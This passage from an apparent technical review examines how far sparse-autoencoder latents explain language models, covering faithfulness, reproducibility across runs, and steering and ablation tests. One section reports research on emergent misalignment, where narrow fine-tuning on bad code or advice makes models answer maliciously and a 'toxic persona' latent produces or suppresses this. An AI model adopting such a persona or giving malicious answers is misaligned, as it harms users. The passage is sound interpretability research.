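Circuits small enough for people to read explain less of a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues hand-labelled an 86-node circuit for subject-verb agreement in sentences with a relative clause between the subject and the verb. They found a sensible algorithm, in which some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and others carry this information past the clause, but the circuit's faithfulness was 0.21.

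#### What the error nodes might contain

*What is the functional role of SAE errors?* repeated the relative-clause test on Gemma-2-2B and again found that the residual-stream errors mattered most. It also found that average faithfulness can be misleading. If the full model barely prefers one verb, the denominator is close to zero and the score can be very large. For example, with m(∅) = 0, m(M) = 0.1 and m(C) = 0.5, faithfulness is 5. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes averaged 0.83 on all prompts, but only 0.53 on the roughly one third where the model was confident. The circuit worked well on about half of these confident prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

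The researchers suspected that the errors contain intermediate steps of a computation that the network spreads over several layers. An SAE trained on a single layer might miss a feature that is only partly formed there. A simpler explanation is that later layers fail because reconstructions are unlike the activations they normally receive, regardless of what information is missing. However, copying the error nodes from the other prompt moved the model towards that prompt's verb, so the errors seem to contain some information about the subject.

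Newer work still includes the reconstruction error as a separate term. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this with SAEs on all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, and so does circuit tracing in larger models. Before any nodes are removed, a graph with error terms matches the model's output by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the latents explain the output.

### Training on the network's output

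Some of the gap may come from the training objective. Squared error rewards an SAE for reproducing any direction with high variance, even one the later layers ignore. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore replaced the reconstruction error with the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE:

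L = KL(ŷ, y) + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

Here y is the original prediction and ŷ is the prediction made from the reconstruction. Only the SAE's weights change during training. Another version adds to the loss the squared differences between later layers' activations with and without the SAE, which encourages the model to reach its prediction through similar intermediate steps.

The researchers compared three SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, whose normal loss was 3.139:

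| Training target | Latents active per token | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

For the same number of active latents, both end-to-end versions increased the loss less than half as much as the ordinary SAE. The version that also used later activations had auto-interpretability scores at least as high as the ordinary SAE's, though end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. Shi and colleagues cite an example of how an ordinary SAE can waste capacity. At one layer, the direction with the most variance had no effect on the output after the first token, yet the ordinary SAE used 593 latents for it, while an end-to-end SAE used two.

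Better training data can also narrow the gap. SAEs for chat models often learn from text joined together and cut into fixed-length blocks. *Breaking the Block* (2025) introduced FAST, a method that keeps the data continuous. With FAST, inserting an SAE changed the loss by at most about 0.5%, compared with up to 51% for SAEs trained on blocks. The largest gaps therefore came from the training procedure, not from a limit of sparse codes. This is progress towards completeness, at least for average loss with one layer replaced at a time.

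A low loss is a less useful test when an SAE is trained on the network's output, because the SAE has optimised almost the same quantity. Braun and colleagues reply that this is the right thing to optimise, because a good explanation of a network should account for its performance. That is a good argument for the objective, but the resulting latents still need other tests. Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2's activations along the directions of inactive latents. End-to-end latents affected the output no more than ordinary ones, and those trained on the output alone had the smallest effect at a similar L0. This does not support the idea that end-to-end training finds more influential directions, though the test does not measure how much the network relies on a latent when it is active.

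The SAE trained on the output alone also changed the activations in every later layer much more than the ordinary SAE did, despite almost the same loss. The model was apparently computing similar predictions in a different way, so the latents may describe a computation the original network does not perform. Adding the later activations to the objective largely removed this difference in the last layers. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) still uses SAEs trained only on KL divergence as a baseline. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, such SAEs learned quite different latents when trained with different seeds. Many dictionaries can therefore preserve a network's output about equally well, and they can't all consist of the network's own variables.

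## Whether repeated training finds the same features

If an SAE's latents were the network's own variables, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them again. Researchers can test this by changing only the random seed, which determines the SAE's initial weights.

### Matching latents between runs

The latents in a dictionary have no natural order, so researchers first have to match the latents from one run to those from another. They usually compare decoder directions by cosine similarity. The simplest method matches each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several latents share that neighbour. A stricter method allows only one-to-one pairs and uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity.

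Suppose latent A1 in one dictionary has similarities of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2 in another, while A2 has similarities of 0.85 with B1 and 0.2 with B2. Nearest-neighbour matching assigns B1 to both A1 and A2. One-to-one matching maximizes total similarity, so it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65 instead of 1.1. In real dictionaries, the two methods rarely give different matches.

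Most studies count a latent as found again if its match has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Chance almost never produces such a match. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions typically has a similarity of about 0.15 with a given latent. But a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of 46 degrees, and at that angle even the best-scaled copy of the match misses 51% of the latent's squared length. A latent that passes therefore has a similar latent in the other dictionary, but not necessarily a duplicate.

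### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order each time. They matched latents between SAEs twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs shared 42% of their latents by this definition. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

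The exact share is somewhat uncertain, since an earlier post by EleutherAI, the research group where both authors work, gave 53% for the same layer and dictionary size. The split between good and bad matches is clearer because similarities cluster around one high value and one low value, with fewer in between.

The overlap rose with longer training and fell with wider dictionaries and more active latents. ReLU and Gated SAEs, which are trained with a sparsity penalty, overlapped more across runs than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents recurred, though in smaller dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the many local optima of the training loss, and suggest that the abrupt cut-off in TopK may increase them.

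Latents without a match had lower auto-interpretability scores on average, but some scored very well. One responded to definite articles and similar words in legal language, and its description scored 0.91. The closest latent in the other run had a similarity of only 0.27 and responded to punctuation and short connecting words. A good label therefore doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same latent.

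### The amount of training data

Some disagreement may simply mean that training stopped too early. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors and matched each with one trained on 500 million. These are their results for Gemma-2-2B, using the same strict definition as Paulo and Belrose:

| Training vectors | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, shared |
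|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

With 5 million vectors, reconstruction was already close to that of the largest run, and with 25 million it was generally very close. Someone who stopped training when reconstruction levelled off would therefore be stopping while the dictionary's latents were still changing.

These figures may even overstate how consistently SAE training finds the same features. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights, in which case some of the agreement could come from the shared start.

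Ghosh and colleagues also prove conditions under which training on a smaller sample should find the same latents as training on the full data. Both runs must have the same objective, the samples must be large enough to represent the same population, training must reach the optimum, and every optimum must contain the same latents. Only the last condition concerns whether the activations determine a unique dictionary. So even if a unique best dictionary exists, poor optimisation could make the runs differ. More data alone can't fix the problem, because Paulo and Belrose's runs still differed after training on 8 billion tokens.

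### Different samples or different mixtures

Training runs can disagree even if every latent is a real feature. A network might represent far more features than an SAE has latents, so each run could find a different selection.

The simplest version of this explanation does not fit the data. If each run drew its 32,768 latents at random from a fixed pool of equally easy features, an overlap of 42% would imply a pool of about 78,000. The chance that a latent had no match in any of eight further runs would be 0.58⁸, or about 1%. But Paulo and Belrose trained with nine seeds and found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one run. Wider dictionaries should also overlap more, since they would cover more of the pool, but they overlap less.

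The results fit better if some features are so common that nearly every run finds them, while the rest come from a very long tail. A latent with a 90% chance of remaining unmatched after eight more runs would have only about a 1.3% chance of recurring in any one of them. The tail would have to be enormous, but this is not absurd for a language model, given how many rare names, phrases and topics occur in text. Wider dictionaries would include more features from the tail, so separate runs would agree less.

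In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent in one SAE reappeared in the others. The average rate was about 75%, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all the runs or almost none. The researchers called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it did so in at most 5%.

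Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. Removing a random set of unstable latents damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

These results could reflect a long tail of minor features, but they could also mean that different runs divide the same part of the activation space in different ways. Unstable latents occupied fewer effective dimensions than stable ones (about 60% of the space, compared with 80%), and the subspace from one run also described the unstable latents of another well. Some of this overlap is expected by chance, because two random subspaces that each fill 60% of a space overlap by about 60%. But in a synthetic test with known features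 confined to a few dimensions, SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual features. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore have an example in which real features exist, but different runs learn different features and no run recovers the real ones.

### One dominant direction

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, focused on the most important latents. They ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one separately to zero in the reconstruction. In GPT-2, only about three of the top 50 had a match in another run on average, compared with nearly half of all latents. If important latents were the network's own variables, we would expect them to be the easiest to find again.

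The explanation is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions, often at particular tokens. Attention layers direct attention to these tokens by default. The values are so large that a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models tested.

An SAE can rebuild this component in many ways. Let v be the PC1 direction, and suppose the activation is a·v, where a is its strength. One latent pointing along v can reproduce it, but so can two latents with directions

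d₊ = 0.5v + 0.87u and d₋ = 0.5v − 0.87u

where u is any direction perpendicular to v. If both latents have the value a, their u components cancel and the result is a·v. Another run may settle on a different perpendicular direction u′, and its latents will then have a similarity of only 0.25 with these. A TopK SAE has no reason to prefer one pair to the other, or to prefer the single latent as long as it has active latents to spare.

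The cancellation also explains why these latents seem so important. Deleting d₊ leaves the large u component of d₋ uncancelled, and three-quarters of the resulting squared error is perpendicular to PC1. When Delisle and Tan removed only the perpendicular part of each top latent's contribution, leaving the reconstruction of PC1 intact, this still caused 88–100% of the average damage in four of the affected models. The ranking had mostly selected latents whose removal disrupted the cancellation.

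#### Removing the direction

To correct this, Delisle and Tan subtracted the PC1 component from each activation, trained the SAE on the remainder, and added the component back before passing the reconstruction to the model. The model still received the signal it uses for attention, but the SAE no longer had to represent it. For most models, they trained five ordinary and five corrected TopK SAEs, each with 64 active latents and four times as many latents as dimensions. They matched latents by nearest neighbour, with the usual threshold of 0.7.

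| Model | PC1's share of variance | All latents, ordinary | Top 50, ordinary | Top 50, PC1 removed | All latents, PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 47% | 5.5% | 73% | 44% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96% | 62% | 4% | 95.5% | 61% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% | 99.5% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 66% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 58% | 92% | 94.5% | 61% |

In some models, the top 50 latents recurred less often than the others. Removing the first principal component (PC1) raised the top 50's sharing rate in those models from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 is less dominant, the top 50 did not recur less often than other latents even before PC1 was removed.

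Two further experiments support the explanation. The first added a penalty on the size of the latents' values, which counts against the two-latent solution more because its values total 2a instead of a. In GPT-2, this penalty alone raised sharing among the top 50 from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. The second used the ordinary SAEs but excluded latents noticeably aligned with PC1 from the ranking. These were at most 4% of the live latents. The top 50 remaining latents recurred 77.5–96% of the time, so the ordinary dictionaries already contained reproducible, fairly important latents.

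This is the best available answer to the objection that SAE latents are artifacts of the random seed. It also explains how Gerasimov and colleagues could find that stable latents matter more, since random samples of latents include few of the ones that reconstruct PC1.

But the reply covers only a small part of each dictionary. In GPT-2, the top 50 are under 2% of the live latents, and across the whole dictionary, the shared fraction stayed between 44% and 68% with or without PC1. These SAEs were trained on only 5 million activation vectors, so more data might raise that figure. The original problem also depends on what replaces a deleted latent's value. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's positive values with other positive values from the same latent instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred even without the correction, compared with only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

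### Dictionaries of different sizes

If latents were the network's own variables, a larger dictionary should keep the latents of a smaller one and add those the smaller one had no room for. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), using eight ReLU SAEs of 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 small and two public SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be divided further).

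#### Stitching

Stitching means inserting a latent from a large SAE into a small one to see whether the error falls. Suppose an input contains two perpendicular features of strength 1, and the small SAE represents only the first, so its squared error is 1. Inserting a latent for the second feature lowers the error to 0. Inserting another latent for the first feature raises the error to 2, because that feature is then counted twice.

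Adding a latent from the larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) to the smaller one tended to lower the error if the latent had no close counterpart there, and to raise it if the latent had one. Of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart among the smaller SAE's 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had similarities of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 3.29 on text where this latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere.

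Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but this does little to undermine the unit claim, because an incomplete list can still be correct. A more serious problem is that some latents in the larger SAEs each closely resembled several latents in a smaller one. This suggests that the larger SAEs combined existing latents as well as adding missing ones.

#### Splitting latents with a second SAE

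Leask and colleagues illustrate the incentive to combine features with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can represent each colour and shape separately, with two latents active on every input. A dictionary of nine can represent each combination, such as "blue square", with a single active latent. This is sparser, but it replaces the six real variables with nine combinations.

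To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It had 2,304 meta-latents and approximated each of the 49,152 directions with about four meta-latents. The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein, for example, split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with E. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

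The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. This is far more than chance, because the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain less than a tenth of the variance of a random vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. But nearly half of the variance remains unexplained, so the listed parts may leave out something specific to Einstein.

Even if the meta-SAE split the Einstein direction perfectly, the network might still compute a variable for Einstein. That variable's direction could be close to those for scientists and Germany because all three should have similar effects on the next word. The meta-SAE divides directions without testing how the network uses them. It does show that neither SAE size is obviously the right one. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a size to suit the task, and say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

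### Agreement without correct features

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely report consistency between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. This would show when features differ from run to run, which the other two do not measure. But a high consistency score would not establish the unit claim, because runs can agree for reasons unrelated to the network's variables.

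SAEs can find similar features because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, shared a seed. They suspect that this explains some of the agreement another team found when it matched Gemma Scope latents between neighbouring layers.

The training objective can also force agreement between runs. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan made the penalty on the latents' values very large, and sharing across the whole dictionary rose from 62.5% to 93%. But the SAE used about 8 active latents instead of 64, and the unexplained share of the variance outside PC1 rose from 23% to 54%. Consistency alone would rank this dictionary as the best of the series, even though it is much worse.

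ReLU SAEs have a similar penalty, so they may be more stable because they find real features more reliably or because the penalty always breaks ties the same way. In the PC1 example, the penalty favours the single dominant direction, which seems the better description. In cases of absorption, it favours the same merged latents every time. Agreement can even be higher when there is less to find. Halfway through the Particle Transformer, SAEs trained on shuffled activations replicated more often than those trained on the real ones.

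### Comparing effects

A matching direction also doesn't show when a latent is active. Li's deletion test on image networks depends on when latents are active, because it compares the effects of two matched latents on the output.

No pair passed in the control with random decoder directions, but that control could not rule out that deleting almost any trained latent has much the same effect. Li later added a control that could, which kept the trained SAEs but paired each latent with another latent's match. None of the 4,608 permuted pairs passed, whereas 54, 230 and 356 of the 512 correctly matched pairs did in the three settings Li tested. The agreement is therefore specific to the individual latents.

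The test is also stricter than the usual threshold. In the setting with the fewest passes, 208 of 512 pairs failed despite encoder and decoder similarities both above 0.7. Counting matches by direction may therefore overstate how many latents two runs share. As a sanity check, Li swapped the encoders among an SAE's latents but kept the decoder directions. None of the 640 pairs passed, although each had a decoder similarity of exactly 1.

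Li also tested whether a regression on all the latents in the other dictionary could reproduce a latent that had no close match there. In each setting, 544 to 2,048 pairs had an encoder or decoder similarity of 0.7 or lower, and at most 11 of them passed. Two runs may still share a subspace, as Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2, because a subspace depends only on the latents' directions. Reproducing a latent's effect also requires the other latents to be active on the right parts of the image and in the right proportions, which they rarely were in these networks.

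## Interventions on single features

Two training runs can produce latents with the same effect on a network's output even if that effect is unrelated to the latents' labels. The use claim requires the effect to fit the label. Researchers test this mainly by changing one latent at a time.

Ablation subtracts a latent's contribution from the activation vector x, and steering adds a chosen amount of its decoder direction:

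ablation: x′ = x − zᵢdᵢ

steering: x′ = x + αdᵢ

Ablation subtracts the latent's contribution, zᵢdᵢ, from x, where zᵢ is the latent's value and dᵢ its decoder direction, so it changes x only where the latent is active. Steering adds αdᵢ, usually at every token, and the experimenter can set the strength α higher than any value the latent reaches by itself. Steering with a negative α differs from ablation because it also subtracts a fixed amount where the latent is inactive. A latent's value never falls below zero, so its label does not describe the resulting activations.

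### Why an effect proves little

Adding a small multiple αdᵢ to x changes the network's score for a given next token by about α(g · dᵢ), where g is the gradient of that score with respect to x. This change is zero only if dᵢ is perpendicular to g, so nearly every direction has some effect.

Strong steering changes a model's output even when the steering direction is meaningless. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, along random directions at a strength of 1,000. The average activation vector in the prompts had a length of about 1,600, and the steering turned the activations by about 50 degrees. The model usually still wrote a recipe when asked for one, but its vocabulary became about a third less varied.

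A convincing test checks a specific prediction and compares the latent with controls matched for strength and activity, unlike the isotropic directions first used for the Particle Transformer. It uses new text rather than the text that suggested the label, because a pattern in one set of articles may be absent from another. It also includes a positive control, an intervention that should succeed. Without one, a failure could mean either that the latent lacks the predicted effect or that the test can't detect it.

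### Ablating latents with assigned concepts

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment with all of these parts. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on two layers of Pythia-160M and two of Pythia-410M. They used one part of their text to train the SAEs, a second to assign concepts to latents and a third to test the effects.

Each concept was a single token. For every latent, the researchers found the next token whose frequency rose most, relative to its usual frequency, when the latent was active. If "York" comes next 0.1% of the time in general but 5% of the time when a latent is active, its enrichment is 50. The researchers took the 150 most enriched latents in each of the four settings, ablated them one at a time on the test text, and calculated

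S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_other) / SE

where ΔL_C is the increase in the model's loss at positions associated with the concept, ΔL_other is the increase elsewhere, and SE is the standard error of the difference. They counted the concept as supported if S exceeded 1.96 and ΔL_C was positive. For example, if the loss rises by 0.30 for "York" and by 0.02 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.10, S is 2.8 and the latent passes.

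The researchers compared each latent with three controls from the same SAE that were active about as often and as strongly but were associated with other concepts. They ablated these controls too and measured the effect on the original latent's concept.

| Setting | Latents tested | Latents supported | Matched controls supported | Positive controls detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
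| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| All | 405 | 0.45 | 0.005 | – |

The rate for matched controls is so low partly because at least two of a latent's three controls had to pass. With one control per latent, the rate was 0.02, still far below 0.45. The concepts assigned to latents from their activity in one set of articles therefore predicted specific effects in other articles, and equally active latents hardly ever had those effects. This is good evidence that the labels carry causal information.

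However, ablation did not support the use claim for 222 of the 405 latents, even though all of them were strongly enriched. Someone who treated enrichment as proof of that claim would have accepted it for more than half the latents without support from ablation.

#### What a failure means

For the positive controls, the researchers ablated the gradient of the concept token's score, a direction that should matter for predicting that token. The test detected 90% of these directions in Pythia-160M. In Pythia-410M, ablating the gradient often hurt predictions of the concept less than other predictions, and did so 93% of the time at layer 8. Because the positive control failed in Pythia-410M, it can't be used to judge the test's sensitivity in that model.

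In the two Pythia-160M settings, 40% of the latents passed and none of the matched controls did. Most of the failures therefore didn't happen because the test misses strong effects. But a small change affects the token's score most in the direction of the gradient, so a test that detects its effect could still miss a weaker one from a latent.

The results were better when the researchers switched latents on where they were normally inactive. In this second test, 65% had the expected effect, including 100 of the 222 that had failed under ablation, and only 30% failed both tests. Some latents may have failed under ablation because other latents supplied the same information. But the second test had no matched controls, so some of its successes may not be specific to the latent.

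The researchers changed several parts of the analysis after seeing a first result, including how they defined a concept and how they ablated a latent. The first version had given 0.46 for latents and 0.07 for controls, so the main contrast does not depend on the changes. The researchers excluded 191 latents because their concepts were too rare in the test text. Counting these latents as failures lowers the share from 0.45 to 0.31. For 118 of them, the concept was "send", as in the name Townsend, which occurred 140 times in one article and never in the test text.

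### When the label describes only the context

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that a label based on the texts that most strongly activate a latent can correctly describe when the latent is active and still be wrong about its effects. One of their examples, a latent in Qwen3-1.7B, is active on phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", which suggests the label "AI self-disclaimer".

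If this latent causes disclaimers, adding more of it should produce more of them, or at least no fewer. The researchers asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and collected 96 answers at each steering strength:

| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer at both positive and negative strengths. At +500, the output often sounded like a philosopher's and described the model as, for example, "deep in contemplation and introspection". A researcher who tried only negative strengths would have seen fewer disclaimers and concluded that the label was correct.

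The example is weaker than the table suggests, because much of the text at +500 was damaged. Only 12 of the 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering. A standard detector for broken text flagged none of the 96. The SAE's developers had also trained it on the base model, whereas Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered the chat version.

In a similar experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the text stayed largely intact, with about 89% of the answers free of heavy repetition. Steering a disclaimer latent to −200 lowered the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 6% to 100%. The label predicts the drop in disclaimers but not the "we" voice, so it seems incomplete rather than wrong. The "we" voice may also come from the negative steering strength, which pushes activations to values the latent never produces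 in normal use.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened the 50 Qwen latents most associated with introspective answers and found no further clear case. In most of the range where the style changed, the text had already broken down. Their study shows that a label based on the contexts where a latent activates can fail to predict the effects of intervening on it, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

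They also found that steering three latents together can have an effect that no test of a single latent would reveal. The three latents, all in Qwen, have labels concerning philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos, and they point in nearly perpendicular directions. Steering any one of them to −500 left answers to practical requests intact. Steering all three to −500 sometimes produced text that looked like a soup recipe, for example, but contained meaningless codes instead of content. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 with random directions that changed the activations about as much and none of 360 with five other sets of three latents. Those five sets damaged the text in other ways, so this failure does seem specific to the original three, although their labels give no reason to expect an effect on recipes.

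### Persona latents and emergent misalignment

The best positive case so far is OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment. Researchers had found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) used an SAE to look for the cause in GPT-4o.

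The researchers trained the SAE, which had 2.1 million latents, on the base model before fine-tuning it on bad advice or code. They then compared each latent's average activity before and after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 latents whose activity had increased most, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment. For each of these, they used the largest steering strength that left at most 10% of answers incoherent.

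The strongest latent is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the voice of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. These results alone would be modest evidence, because the researchers chose the latent from 1,000 candidates for its effect on misalignment.

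Other findings did not follow from that choice. The latent's activity distinguished prompts that ask a model to adopt a rule-breaking persona from other attempts to get around its safeguards, with an AUROC of 0.93. Its effects also differed from those of related latents. It led the model to recommend illegal acts more often without reducing its accuracy, while a latent for satire caused factual errors.

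The most informative experiment measured how adding the toxic persona latent to the original model changed its loss on advice datasets. Fine-tuning changes a model in whatever way lowers its loss on the new data, so if fine-tuning on bad advice works by strengthening this latent, adding it should already lower the loss on bad advice. Wang and colleagues found that it did for every dataset of incorrect advice, and that it raised the loss for almost every dataset of correct advice. The lower loss gives a reason why training on narrow bad advice would strengthen a latent with such broad effects.

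#### A baseline of other latents

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models and added a comparison with randomly chosen latents. They fine-tuned each model on either harmful or sound advice from the same field and ranked latents by the difference in activity. From the 200 latents at each end of the ranking, they chose 25 to 39 per model whose descriptions suggested a connection to misalignment or safety.

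The baseline was 50 latents per model, drawn at random from the same highly ranked pool. The table shows the average of each latent's highest misalignment rate, counting only strengths at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

| Model | Chosen by description | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

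Vetter and colleagues selected latents from their descriptions before steering, so the gap shows that the descriptions help predict effects. The gap may be slightly too large, because they tried extra steering strengths for promising latents. The descriptions were still far from sufficient, since only 25 of the 126 selected latents across all four models caused misalignment. The increase in a latent's activity from fine-tuning did not predict how well it worked for steering.

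Steering with the strongest latent, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Steering can therefore produce more misalignment than the fine-tuning it is meant to explain. Suppressing misalignment is also less specific than causing it. Adding a latent for polite expressions of uncertainty to a misaligned Gemma 2 lowered its misalignment rate from 27.5% to 1.25%, about as well as subtracting a latent for megalomania, but this is not good evidence that a lack of politeness caused the misalignment.

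These experiments support the claim that the network uses several persona latents. They do not show that such latents are the network's own units, because a nearby direction might work as well. For example, causal editing succeeded even when the decoder directions were partly random.

### Comparisons with supervised methods

If latents were the variables a model computes with, we might expect to control the model very well by changing them. *AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers from written descriptions of SAE latents. The model had to follow an unrelated instruction while working the concept into its answer. A language model then scored the answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: the concept, the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three,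 so a zero on any one made the final score zero.

Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than even difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. They also did worse at detecting concepts in text.

Other results from 2025 were similar. According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, Kantamneni and colleagues found no practical advantage for SAEs in sparse probing. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests in unfamiliar data better than probes limited to a few SAE latents, and it made SAE research a lower priority.

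#### A partial rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because many of its latents had poor labels. They relabelled latents from Gemma-2-9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag to latents that were active in posts with that tag and inactive in others, and kept up to 50 of the best pairs per site. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent.

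With these labels, steering on several sites scored about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, had in AxBench, but below prompting. On the concept score alone, the gap with prompting mostly closed. When Jørgensen and Hansen instead used the published labels of 100 randomly drawn latents, the scores were about as low as AxBench had reported.

The simpler concepts probably account for part of the improvement, since prompting also scored higher with them. They also make the comparison with LoRA loose, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. The selection included a filter for latents likely to steer well, but removing it made little difference. This is directly relevant to the use claim, because it means that labels based only on when latents were active were enough to predict what many of them would do.

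#### What a loss to supervised methods implies

The fact that steering works less well than prompting is weak evidence about how a network computes. Developers train chat models to follow written instructions, so a prompt uses the whole model as they intended, while steering adds one fixed vector at one layer. Such a crude intervention could easily be less effective than a prompt even if the vector represents a variable the network uses.

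The concept detection result is more relevant, because difference-in-means reads the same activations as the SAE. The result shows that the activations contained the information in a simple linear form, and that the latent with the matching description captured less of it. This is a problem for the unit claim if the concept is one of the network's variables. But AxBench took its concepts from descriptions of latents, so a poor description could make an accurate latent score badly. Supervised methods are also trained on labelled examples of the concept, whereas an SAE has to decompose the whole activation without labels. On SynthSAEBench, supervised classifiers beat SAEs even though many of the latents tracked true features well.

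Even the best result in a steering comparison would not show that the network uses a vector as a unit. A difference-in-means vector, for example, can steer well, but it is an average over many texts and may combine several variables that happen to occur together.

### From single latents to whole dictionaries

The evidence supports the use claim for particular latents whose effects researchers have predicted and compared with good controls. These include the toxic persona latent, some of its counterparts in open models, and 183 latents in the Pythia experiment. In each case, changing the latent has an effect that fits its label. This does not show that the latent is the only way to produce that effect, or that the label covers everything the latent does.

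None of these results describes a typical latent. The 183 supported latents came from dictionaries totaling 28,672 latents, of which the researchers tested only the most enriched. The pass rate was 55% among the ten most enriched latents in each setting and 45% among all those tested, so it may be lower still among the thousands they did not test. Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most 50 pairs per site from dictionaries of about 131,000 latents.

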